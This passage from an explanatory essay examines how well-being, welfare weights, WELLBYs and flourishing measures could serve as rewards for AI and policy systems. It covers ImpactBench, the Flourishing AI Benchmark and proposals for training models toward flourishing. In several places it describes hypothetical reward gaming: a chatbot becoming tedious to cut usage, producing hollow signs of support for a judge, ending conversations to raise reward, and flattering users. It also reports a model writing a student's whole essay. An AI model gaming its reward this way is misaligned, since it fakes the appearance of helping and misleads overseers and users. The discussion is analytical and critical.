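| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Time off reduced loneliness, whatever the usual daily time |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Almost no relationship |

More minutes of use were associated with worse outcomes in one study, better outcomes in another and neither in a third. The studies differ in their users, products and measures, so these results don't strictly contradict one another. But they offer little support for rewarding a chatbot for more minutes of use, on the theory that people return to what is good for them, or for rewarding it for fewer.

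Even a consistent correlation between loneliness and minutes of chatbot use would not justify rewarding a chatbot for reducing those minutes. Suppose lonely people always talked to chatbots for longer because they were lonely. Minutes would then be a useful warning sign, and a service could use them to decide whom to ask about loneliness. But a chatbot rewarded for reducing them could do so by becoming slow and tedious, which would leave people as lonely as before. Only the deactivation experiment comes close to testing how deliberately changing usage affects well-being. But the researchers changed whether people used AI at all, so we may learn little from it about the effect of ten minutes more or less. They also measured the fall in loneliness by asking people about it.

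## Public policy: adding up well-being across people

A council that funds befriending visits to reduce loneliness has a limited budget, and each visit to one resident leaves less money for the others. Zhao describes people in this position as coupled through scarce capacity, so that the value of a system that chooses among them depends on its effect on everyone who waits as well as on the person it picks. Even with a perfect measure of each resident's well-being, the system's reward would still have to specify how much a gain to one person counts against a gain to another.

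### Three rules for adding up

A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns the well-being of everyone in a group into one score. The simplest is the *sum* of people's scores. A *priority* rule also adds up scores, but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. For example, it can add the square roots of people's scores, since a square root rises fastest at the bottom of the scale. A *worst-off first* rule ranks outcomes by the lowest score in each, and usually breaks ties by the next lowest. People often associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls, though he applied it to things like income and opportunities, not to well-being.

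Suppose the council can afford one of three programmes and expects Ann and Ben to rate their lives as follows afterwards.

| Programme | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job coaching | 2 | 10 | 12 | 4.58 | 2 |
| Community centre | 4 | 7 | 11 | 4.65 | 4 |
| Home visits | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 5 |

Job coaching ranks first by the sum, the community centre by the sum of square roots, and home visits by the worst-off-first rule. Each rule has a drawback. Using the sum leaves Ann at 2 because Ben does so well. Worst-off first would justify any loss to Ben that still left him above Ann, in exchange for the slightest gain to her. The priority rule avoids both extremes, but somebody has to choose the curve. A gentler curve than the square root would put job coaching first, and a much steeper one would put home visits first.

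The square root appeared earlier as a possible correction for happiness ratings whose steps may be unequal. Here it reflects a moral view that gains matter more when they go to the worse off. The arithmetic is identical, so an engineer who found a square root in the council's code could not tell which purpose it served.

Calling for fairness doesn't settle the choice either. Zhao notes that equal treatment, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health outcomes lead to different allocations when resources are scarce, and that no fairness metric resolves the dispute. He wants researchers to report several of these and state which one they chose.

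### Putting weights on money

Governments usually count benefits in money. A *welfare weight* says how much a gain to one person counts against an equal gain to another, and the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, gives a formula:

weight of a group = (median income of the country ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust both incomes for the size and make-up of households. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.41. Suppose a scheme costs a richer group £200 and brings a poorer one £100, a net loss of £100 before weighting. If these are the two groups' incomes, weighting makes the poorer group's gain worth £246 and the richer group's loss £81, for a net gain of £165. Officials must show decision makers both the weighted and unweighted results.

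The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. The estimate is uncertain enough that the UK Treasury uses an equivalent figure of 1.0 in its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which covers benefits to future and probably richer people. With an exponent of 1.0, the poorer group's weight would fall from 2.46 to 2.

These weights are used because £100 adds more to the well-being of a poor household than to that of a rich one, so someone who wanted only the largest total well-being would use them too. They are easily mistaken for a priority rule, which would add a second weight because it treats gains in well-being as morally more important when they go to people who have little of it.

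### The WELLBY

British officials can also count well-being directly. A *WELLBY* is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. If a befriending scheme raises the ratings of 200 people by 0.5 points for two years, it produces 0.5 × 200 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The scheme's benefits are therefore worth £2.6 million, or between £2 million and £3.2 million, before a small discount for the second year. If the scheme cost £2.4 million, its benefits would exceed its cost at the central value but not at the low one.

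The low figure comes from the price the Treasury already put on a quality-adjusted life year, about £70,000 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the guidance assumes that a life as bad as death would rate a 1. A year of full health is then worth seven points, so a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or about £10,000. The assumption about death is shaky, though. The guidance cites a small British study that put that rating at about 2, which would make a WELLBY worth £11,693.

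The high figure comes from the research that the guidance relies on, in which life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income. At the rate for very small gains, someone on average earnings of £30,673 would therefore pay £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or about £15,650, per point. The central value is the rounded midpoint of the two estimates.

Someone earning twice the average would pay twice as much per point under the second method, so a reward based on willingness to pay would favour the rich. The Treasury instead applies the average value to everybody, on grounds of equity. The most recent figure, from CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, is £15,920 in 2024 prices. CEP researcher Isaac Parkes proposes a separate unit for children, whose well-being has had no agreed value.

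A reward measured in WELLBYs adds up changes in life satisfaction across people. A gain of half a point for 200 people counts the same as two points for 50 people or a tenth of a point for 1,000 people, whether they started at 2 or at 8. This assumes that different people's ratings are comparable. The Treasury's illustration of a youth programme multiplies a poor young worker's extra income by 2.4 but does not weight the 0.46-point gain in life satisfaction that comes with a job.

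Choosing programmes by their cost per WELLBY can also steer money away from people with the greatest needs. Another of the Treasury's illustrations compares two programmes for patients in deprived areas. One costs £2,000 a person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 over the year, and the other costs £550 and raises it by 0.55. The first costs about £3,200 per WELLBY and the second £1,000, so a system with a fixed budget would fund only the second. That seems right if the patients are alike, but if only the first programme helps people with severe mental illness, they get nothing. Green social prescribing schemes in England, which refer patients to activities in nature, have run into a similar problem. *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing* (2026) reports that the WELLBY worked less well for costly, targeted support for people with severe mental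 health needs, and suggests that clinical measures may suit it better.

In government, the total is only advice. The UK government forbids officials to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold, and asks decision makers to consider effects that nobody can price. Decision makers often don't see WELLBYs. In *Wellbeing and the Budget*, the campaign group World Wellbeing Movement complains that departments use the Treasury's wellbeing guidance in a limited and inconsistent way. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the Chancellor promised a meeting but no revision, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). A learning system with WELLBYs in its reward would use them in every decision, and would leave out the minister's final judgement unless someone built it in.

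### Adaptation and rights

People who live with poverty or illness for a long time can come to hope for less. In the 1980s the economist Amartya Sen argued that a measure based on satisfaction then understates what they lack. Suppose the council closes a bus route and a woman can no longer visit her friends. Her rating falls from 7 to 5 in the first year, rises to 6 in the second and stays at 6.5 for the next three. She has lost 2 + 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 WELLBYs. A neighbour whose rating also falls from 7 to 5 but stays there for all five years has lost 10. A system that could restore transport for only one of them would choose the neighbour, although both have been without a bus for the same time.

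One reply is that the woman is better off than her neighbour. She may have found new friends nearby, and treating her as if she were still at 5 would take help from people who are at 5 now. Another is that adaptation is incomplete. According to HM Treasury guidance, mental health conditions have a lasting effect on well-being, and analysts should model adaptation where it occurs. These replies are convincing if the woman has rebuilt her life, but much less so if she has stopped expecting to see anyone. A rating of 6.5 is possible in either case, so the council would have to ask what she is able to do, which is a different measure from how satisfied she feels.

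The objection from rights is that adding up well-being lets small gains to many people outweigh a serious loss to a few. Suppose closing a hostel would raise the life satisfaction of 1,000 neighbours by 0.02 points each for a year, a total gain of 20 WELLBYs, and lower that of its eight residents by two points each, a total loss of 16. A system that maximizes WELLBYs would close the hostel, even if the residents had a legal right to stay.

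Defenders of the sum can answer that no survey could detect a gain of 0.02, and that the calculation leaves out other tenants' fear that they will be next. Including that fear might well reverse the result. But the residents' protection would then depend on the number of neighbours, since 2,000 neighbours would together gain 40 WELLBYs. Making tenancy rights a constraint protects the residents however many neighbours there are.

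Constraints can't replace the sum, however. Nobody has a right to a particular befriending visit, so rights don't settle most of the council's decisions about allocation. Some rights also cost money to enforce. A guarantee of legal help for tenants draws on the same budget as the visits, and the council still has to decide how much to spend on each.

### A tax schedule learned in simulation

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to train a system on a social welfare function. In its simulated economy, workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses for money. They learned by reinforcement to balance after-tax income against effort. A second learning system, the planner, set the tax rates and was rewarded according to a measure of how well the whole economy was doing.

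Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable, because each is learning about a world that the other keeps changing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the remedy, which was to let the workers get used to random taxes before the planner started learning alongside them.

In the main version the planner's reward was equality times productivity. Productivity is the total amount of money that the workers have. Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, scaled so that it is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one worker has everything. The product looks like a neutral compromise, but with four workers it works out to exactly this:

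equality × productivity = 2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × third poorest + 0 × richest

If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins, the score is 20 + 26.7 + 20 + 0 = 66.7. If the richest worker then doubles her money to 200, the score stays at 66.7 because the rise in productivity and the fall in equality cancel out. The score therefore contains welfare weights, which depend on workers' rank rather than how poor they are, and the richest worker's weight is zero. The score also ignores effort, so it would double if everybody doubled their money by working until they were exhausted.

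Zheng and colleagues reported that the learned taxes beat the alternatives on this trade-off by 16%. The alternatives included a schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal income tax. The learned schedule had a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low incomes. The weights make this unsurprising, because taking money from the richest worker doesn't lower the planner's score unless that worker responds by earning less.

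*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a later version used the same method with two different rewards. In a one-step economy where Saez's theory gives the best tax, the system found that tax to within statistical noise, which is good evidence that the method works. In one variant of the richer economy with four workers, it beat the Saez schedule by 12% on equality times productivity, and by 8% on a sum of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with lower incomes.

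These results come from simulated workers, who can do only what the programmers allowed. They can avoid some tax by changing when they earn, and the learned taxes still performed well when they did, but they can't emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the planner out. The 16% advantage over the Saez schedule did not carry over when Zheng and colleagues tried a learned tax on people who played the game online. It did about as well as Saez on equality and productivity, though better on the income-weighted measure.

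### What an existing programme implies

A designer might try to infer the weights from what a government already does instead of choosing them. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed a method for this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families if their children went to school and the family attended health check-ups.

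A programme may put a household first because the household would benefit more or because its benefit counts for more. Björkegren and colleagues separate the two explanations. PROGRESA began with a randomized trial, so they could use machine learning to estimate how much each household gained in consumption, school days not missed and young children's days free of illness. They then looked for weights on household types and on the three outcomes that would explain the programme's actual ranking of households.

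Suppose a programme gives indigenous households 1.2 times the priority of other households, and they gain twice as much from it. Equal weights on everyone's gains would give them twice the priority, so the implied weight on their welfare is 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 times the weight on other households' welfare. Björkegren and colleagues found this pattern in PROGRESA. The programme favoured indigenous households, but they benefited so much more than others that its choices implied a lower weight on their welfare.

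An auditor who only counted recipients would have concluded the opposite. Officials ranked households by a poverty score, not by predicted gains, and could not have known the gains before the programme started, so the result doesn't show that anyone in the Mexican government valued indigenous families less. The estimate also covers only three outcomes, and families may have gained in other ways.

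Copying past choices is risky for a reward designer, because a system trained to imitate PROGRESA's choices would learn the lower weight and apply it to the next programme, where it might go unnoticed. A government can use the same calculation as an audit, to see what weights its choices imply and decide whether it agrees with them. Björkegren and colleagues also inferred weights from a survey, which offer a standard to compare the programme's weights with.

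### The poorest or those who gain most

Programs like PROGRESA use poverty scores to choose recipients, on the assumption that the people in greatest need are the right people to help. Johannes Haushofer and colleagues examined that assumption in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), using data from a charity that gave cash to households in Kenya. They trained models to predict which households were poorest and which would gain most from the money. They found that targeting on deprivation alone was generally unattractive, even for a planner with strongly redistributive aims.

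Suppose one household lives on £1 a day and would turn a grant into an extra 30p a day, while another lives on £2 and would turn the same grant into an extra £1, perhaps because it has a shop to invest in. With the Treasury's exponent of 1.3, a pound to the poorer household counts 2.46 times as much, so its gain is worth 74p against the other's £1, and the grant goes to the better-off household. The poorer household comes first only if the exponent is above about 1.74. Someone who puts the worst-off first would still give the grant to the poorer household.

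Targeting on impact also carries a risk, because the predictions depend on past allocations. Zhao points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce its observed benefit, which then seems to justify giving it less again. For example, a household without a shop may gain little from a grant because nobody has ever lent it money.

### From a stated priority to a reward

An outreach service for mothers in India involves all these choices. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends health information by automated phone call to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff can personally call only some of them. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used the call records of more than 300,000 women to predict who might drop out. In a pilot, staff who acted on the predictions raised engagement measures by 61%.

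Nishtala and colleagues then treated the allocation of calls as a *restless bandit* problem. Each woman is either listening or not, and her state can change from week to week whether or not anyone calls her, but a personal call changes the odds. The system searches for the allocation of a fixed number of weekly calls that gives the highest return. In a later field study with about 23,000 women, Aditya Mate and colleagues reported that this method reduced drops in engagement by about 30%.

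The basic reward is one point for each woman who listens, so it adds up a proxy for health across women. Suppose there is one call to make. Without a call, Asha has an 80% chance of listening next week, Bina 30% and Chitra 5%. A call would raise those chances to 85%, 50% and 10% respectively. Bina gets the call because it raises her chance by 20 percentage points, compared with only five for either of the others. Chitra, who is least likely to hear any health advice, may never get a call.

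Suppose ARMMAN decides to give priority to the poorest women, and Chitra is one of them. An engineer could rewrite the reward, but health workers can't easily do so. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), Nikhil Behari and colleagues used a language model to turn a priority stated in ordinary words into a reward function, written as computer code. The model then revises the code based on which women would get calls in a simulation.

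The simulation is essential because a stated priority doesn't include a numerical weight. If the model wrote a reward of two points for a poor woman who listens, the code would look like a faithful translation of the request. But the call to Chitra would then be worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 points against Bina's 0.20, so Bina would still get it. Chitra gets the call only if the weight is above four. Behari and colleagues tested the method in simulation with Google's Gemini Pro and found that written requests were enough to change who benefited. They did not test it on live calls, so the results show that the model can follow an instruction, but not that doing so made mothers or babies healthier.

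Priorities also compete, since favouring poor women may take calls away from older women, whom ARMMAN may want to favour too. In *Balancing Act* (2024), Shresth Verma and colleagues use a language model to propose several reward functions. A simulation estimates how well each one serves each priority, and a separate component picks one using a social welfare function that the user has selected. If one candidate meets the two priorities by 80% and 20%, and another meets both by 45%, adding the scores favours the first, while maximising the lowest score favours the second. In their experiments, this method selected more effective and more balanced rewards than leaving the trade-off to the language model.

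It also makes the system easier to check. Zhao asks for a record that traces what a stakeholder said to the reward term or constraint it became, and then to the system's behaviour, because fluent text can hide a disagreement. With Verma and colleagues' method, a health worker who dislikes the result can at least find the rule that produced it. Someone at ARMMAN still has to select that rule, and the women waiting for calls may see it differently.

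## Flourishing: many goods in one measure

The woman who lost her bus route eventually rated her life at 6.5, and she could have given that answer whether she had found new friends or had stopped expecting to see her old ones. A measure of *flourishing* would include separate ratings of her friendships and of other goods, such as her health and sense of purpose. Flourishing is therefore broader than happiness, which is only how she feels. It is also more specific than well-being, because it always consists of several goods, while some theories of well-being recognize only one, such as pleasure. A designer who rewards flourishing has to decide which goods to include, how to measure each one and how much each should count.

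### What people do and what they could do

The idea goes back to Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, which translators render as happiness or flourishing. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes it as activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life. Having good qualities isn't enough, because someone could have them and sleep through life. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where prizes go to people who compete, not to the strongest people in the crowd. On his view, the woman flourishes while she is doing things with her friends, and the bus matters because it gets her there.

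The *capability approach*, which Amartya Sen developed and Martha Nussbaum extended, gives the bus itself more importance. Sen distinguishes *functionings*, the things a person is and does, from *capabilities*, the functionings within her reach. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but only the first could choose to eat. Two neighbours may both stay at home on Saturday, one because she likes quiet weekends and the other because she has no bus. A council that counted trips would find no difference between them, but Sen would say that the second neighbour lacks an important capability.

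Capabilities are hard to reward because a system that learns from bus card and phone records has direct data on what people do, but not on what they could have done. The council could ask residents whether they would be able to visit a friend if they wanted to, but people may misjudge options they have never tried.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people and play. She argues that a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. A weighted sum cannot express such minimums, so a designer who agreed with her would treat them as constraints. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list because he thinks choosing and weighting capabilities is a matter for public discussion.

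### VanderWeele's questionnaire

Recent attempts in AI research to measure flourishing mostly build on the work of Tyler VanderWeele, a Harvard epidemiologist. In 2017 he proposed five domains: happiness (which includes life satisfaction), physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that he chose goods that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake.

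People answer two questions per domain on a scale from 0 to 10. For relationships, they rate how content they are with their friendships and relationships, and how close these come to being as satisfying as they want. The overall score is the average of the ten answers. A longer version adds two questions about money and material worries. VanderWeele treats financial stability as a way to keep the other goods, not as an end in itself.

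Suppose the woman scores 6.5 for happiness, 7 for health, 6 for purpose, 8 for character and 3 for relationships. Her average is 6.1, close to her life-satisfaction rating of 6.5. A council that saw only the average would learn almost nothing new about her friendships. The questionnaire's advantage is that it scores the five areas separately, and combining those scores into a single reward would lose that detail.

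The Global Flourishing Study includes these questions in a much longer survey and follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years. In the first results, which VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. Young adults scored lower than older people in many of the countries, and several rich countries scored well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships. Hilliard and colleagues found that, on average, ratings of happiness and life satisfaction were highest among people who were older, married, retired or more educated, and among those who attended religious services more than once a week. These are correlations, and the causation could run either way. For example, people in good health and good spirits find it easier to get to a service.

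The ranking of countries is less reliable than the comparisons within them. Japanese respondents tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, and may find it boastful to claim that they act to promote good in all circumstances. Words such as "purpose" may also change meaning in translation. Calibration questions about shapes on a screen, like those of Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, could correct for the tendency to choose middle answers, but not for translation problems. An international charity that sent its money wherever the average score was lowest would choose Japan over Indonesia, perhaps partly because Japanese respondents answer more cautiously.

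### Choosing the weights

Even when the scores for each domain are accurate, the choice of programme can depend on how the domains are weighted. Suppose the council can afford one of two programmes. Programme A adds 2 points of health and none of purpose, and programme B adds 0.5 points of health and 1 of purpose. With equal weights, A is worth (2 + 0)/2 = 1.0 and B is worth (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the council picks A. If purpose counts twice as much as health, A is worth (2 + 0)/3 = 0.67 and B is worth (0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.83, so it picks B. The two programmes tie when purpose counts 1.5 times as much as health.

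An unweighted average of questions still weights each domain by its number of questions. Two of VanderWeele's ten questions are about health, so health has a weight of one-fifth. If he had made physical and mental health separate domains with two questions each, health would have had a weight of one-third. Adding the two questions about money to the original ten lowers the weight of health to one-sixth, although nobody has decided that health matters less.

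The formula for the average matters too. An *arithmetic mean* adds the scores and divides by their number. A *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes a root (the square root for two scores). The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean when the scores are unequal, so it favours improving whichever good a person has least of. The table shows the effect for a resident who starts with 6 for health and 3 for purpose.

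| | Health | Purpose | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.24 |
| Programme A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.90 |
| Programme B | 6.5 | 4 | 5.25 | 5.10 |

A scores higher on the arithmetic mean and B on the geometric mean, even though both means weight health and purpose equally. For a resident who starts at 3 for health and 6 for purpose, A scores higher on both means.

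With a geometric mean, the relative value of two goods depends on how much of each a person has. For someone with 8 for health and 2 for purpose, a small gain in purpose counts four times as much as an equal gain in health. This can have strange results. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and length of life, to a geometric mean. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated that, under the new index, an extra year of life in Zimbabwe was worth about 50 cents of annual income per person, compared with thousands of dollars in the richest countries. Incomes in Zimbabwe were so low that a small rise had a large effect on the index. The problem is more extreme when one score is zero, because the geometric mean is then zero too. If a resident rated her purpose at 0, curing her of a serious illness would not improve her overall score.

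Researchers can infer weights from people's choices instead of picking the weights themselves. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between hypothetical options, each with slightly more of some aspects and slightly less of others. The more readily people give up one aspect for another, the more weight the second aspect gets. Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, and so did aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. An index based only on happiness and life satisfaction would therefore omit much of what these people said they would choose.

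The council could pick between its two programmes just by finding out whether residents would give up more or less than 1.5 points of health for a point of purpose. But people can choose badly. Most of the students in Kahneman's cold-water experiment chose the longer pain, and people who have never been seriously ill may misjudge what illness is like. In a 2012 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier, and the answers matched 83% of the time. The other 17% could be mistakes, or cases in which people knowingly preferred something else to their own happiness. A researcher could not tell these apart without already having a view of what is good for people, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

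### Grading chatbots on flourishing

Computer scientists have wanted to build flourishing into software for some time. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) imagined recommender systems that would direct people to the right jobs, partners and books, sometimes before they felt a need for them. They wrote in their conclusion that "the perfect life is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path." An Aristotelian could object that someone following a computed path misses much of the activity that makes up flourishing.

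More recent projects start by measuring how chatbots behave. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organizations, led the work on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues describe. It contains 1,229 questions in seven dimensions: VanderWeele's five domains, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and the rest ask for advice on realistic situations. Language models acting as experts grade the advice. A finance question, for instance, also counts towards relationships if the answer suggests talking to one's family. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three parts: correct answers, advice on that dimension's questions, and relevant advice on questions from other dimensions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

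The best of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100. None reached the overall target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The Faith dimension had the lowest average by far, at 35, and o3 scored 43 on it. The geometric mean of o3's scores on the other six dimensions is 78.

Including faith therefore makes a noticeable difference, and Hilliard and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. They cite research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, that people with an active church life flourish more in other respects. That would make religion a route to flourishing, as VanderWeele believes, but not a component of it. They also say that communion with God is central to what many religious people mean by flourishing. This is a better reason to include faith when a religious person uses the model than when anyone else does.

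The character results may lack construct validity. GPT-4o mini got only 6% of the multiple-choice moral questions right, when random guessing would get about 25%, but it scored 85% for its written advice on character. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the question format more than with the model's moral views. The geometric mean still pulled its character score down to 34, while the arithmetic mean of the same three parts would have been 58.

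ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and several universities released in October 2026, tests models through conversations instead of single questions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Each metric describes either a desirable behaviour, which the model must show to pass, or a harmful one, which it must avoid. A second language model plays the user, a teenager or an adult, for up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure. A third model judges the conversation. In one scenario, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, then mentions an approaching deadline. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the courses.

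In 48,540 conversations, ten leading models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harm. They did worst on learning and skills, where they passed 45.9% and 16.3% respectively. In one scenario, a student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis and an outline. Claude Sonnet 5 eventually wrote the whole essay, though it later refused to invent citations.

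The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, which is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But the 19 outside experts covered only 18 of the 809 metrics. On four metrics where several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, and least often about whether a model had supported learning. Matching the majority means less when the experts disagree this much. The experts judged that the example conversations properly tested the metrics in 20 of 33 assessments, said they did not in three and were unsure in ten.

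Weighting also affects these results. The main scores count every conversation equally, so benchmarks with more metrics have more influence. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Luna beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 66.3% to 63.6% in the main scores, but Sonnet leads by 59.3% to 58.5% when every benchmark has the same weight. GPT-5.6 Terra comes first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last either way, so weighting affects the middle of the ranking more than the top and bottom. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend reading the results as a profile of strengths and weaknesses. But the public is more likely to see MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, a website with letter grades on an "AI Nutrition Label". On an example label in the paper, Luna gets a B− overall and an F for promoting learning.

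### Good conduct and good lives

The user in an ImpactBench conversation is a language model, so nobody's life gets better or worse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure behavioural proxies, and that a model could pass a test of support for agency without making anyone more independent. A real learner might ignore the invitation to weigh the courses. Dependence and loss of skill may also take months to develop, so a six-turn test can't track them. The failure rates don't describe ordinary use, since the simulated users push the models to fail.

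Advice can also look good but do little to help people. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. A benchmark that graded only the advice could have missed this.

The gap between conduct and outcomes becomes more serious if developers train on the scores, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest using test failures in training. Suppose a model earned a point for every metric it passed. In the scenario with the two courses, it could recommend programming and add, "But what matters most to you?" The judge might well accept this even if the learner never thought about the question. A learner who had already compared the courses for weeks, and sensibly wanted a second opinion, would get the same question. The model would learn to produce signs of support that a judge can recognize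 in a transcript.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark would create a different incentive because it gives the minimum score of zero both to harmful advice and to answers that defer to someone else or don't address the question. A model trained on this score would lose nothing by guessing when it should have sent the user to a doctor. The theorem about omitted goods applies to both benchmarks, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues name democratic participation as an area future metrics should cover.

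Some metrics are useful without any evidence about outcomes. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to keep secrets from her parents has behaved badly even if no harm follows, so developers could treat avoiding such behaviour as a constraint. For goods such as learning and friendship, where the outcome for the person is what matters, the metrics are better used as an early warning to help researchers choose which real users to study.

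### Training for flourishing

Two papers from 2026 propose making flourishing a goal of training. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that most work on AI alignment tries to prevent harm. A model can follow every safety rule and still flatter its users or leave them no wiser. They want developers to add training text that shows people thriving, to reward traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and to build memory systems that put users' long-term projects ahead of their impulsive requests.

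They also suggest that models trained to support flourishing may avoid faults such as flattery without a separate rule against each one. They argue mainly by analogy with psychology, where methods for building strengths have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The analogy makes the idea worth testing but provides little evidence about how language models generalize from their training.

Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that flourishing is poorly defined and that any choice of values will seem wrong or even harmful to many people. To avoid paternalism, they want users and communities to decide what a system aims at. They also decline to choose between theories of well-being, and describe pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue as supporting one another. These goods often do support one another, but the choice between Rosa's two cancer drugs was between more time and more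 comfort. Few users have worked out how much health they would give up for more purpose, so the developer's default weights would probably determine the outcome in many such cases.

Anderson and colleagues make a narrower proposal. Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgements of which reply is better, and such judgements favour replies that please at once. Suppose someone asks again and again whether a romantic interest likes her. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues therefore want companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. They describe three possible training signals, in order of cost:

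- features of a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty;
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user;
- comparisons between whole conversations, based on which left people with less regret or more clarity.

The second signal could reward each reply according to how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the final reward is the user's rating, a month later, of how clearly she sees her situation. The model predicts a 4 at the start, a 7 after a flattering reply and a 5 when her doubts return, and she then answers 6. The changes of +3, −2 and +1 add up to 2, the difference between her answer and the first prediction, so the temporary boost from flattery adds nothing to the total. This is a simple case of *potential-based shaping*, which gives a learning system earlier feedback without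 changing which behaviour is best. It works here only if the user answers. If the system used its last prediction whenever she didn't, it would gain reward by ending conversations when that prediction was high.

Shaping also leaves open what the final rating should measure, as Anderson and colleagues point out. Clarity, low regret and progress towards goals are different goods, so they still have to be weighted against each other. A model rewarded for low regret might steer people away from ambitious plans that could fail. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys can be sparse, biased and intrusive, but reply that companies already train on engagement, which shapes people's lives without any comparable check. This is a good argument for running the surveys, but it doesn't show that the answers are reliable enough to train on. Anderson and colleagues suggest using them for evaluation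 first and for training only after validation.

Laukkonen and colleagues also look for signals that arrive sooner. They propose measuring changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, as well as *scaffolded success*, in which an assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. On this last measure, an assistant for tax returns would score well only if its user needed less help the following year. Testing that would require asking the user to try part of the next return alone, even though they may never have wanted to learn how.

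## Learning, virtue and autonomy: the reward in education

An adult who wants her tax return finished may not want to learn how to do it. But a school assigns a 14-year-old an essay for what she will learn by writing it, not because anyone needs the essay. A tutoring system therefore needs a reward that tracks changes in the pupil, and educators have long disagreed about which changes they want.

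### What a school is for

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Democracy and Education* (1916) that education has no goal beyond further growth. On his view, a good lesson leaves a pupil more able and more willing to go on learning. He later warned against assuming that pupils learn only the topic in front of them. A boy who learns fractions may also learn to hate mathematics, and the hatred may last longer than the skill.

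Gert Biesta, a philosopher of education, distinguishes three purposes of education. *Qualification* gives pupils the knowledge and skills to do something. *Socialization* brings them into existing practices and traditions, including those of a democracy. *Subjectification*, or personal formation, is becoming someone who acts on her own judgement. Suppose Maya, a 14-year-old, practises algebra with an app every evening. Each purpose suggests a different reward for the app, and the app could earn each reward without achieving the purpose.

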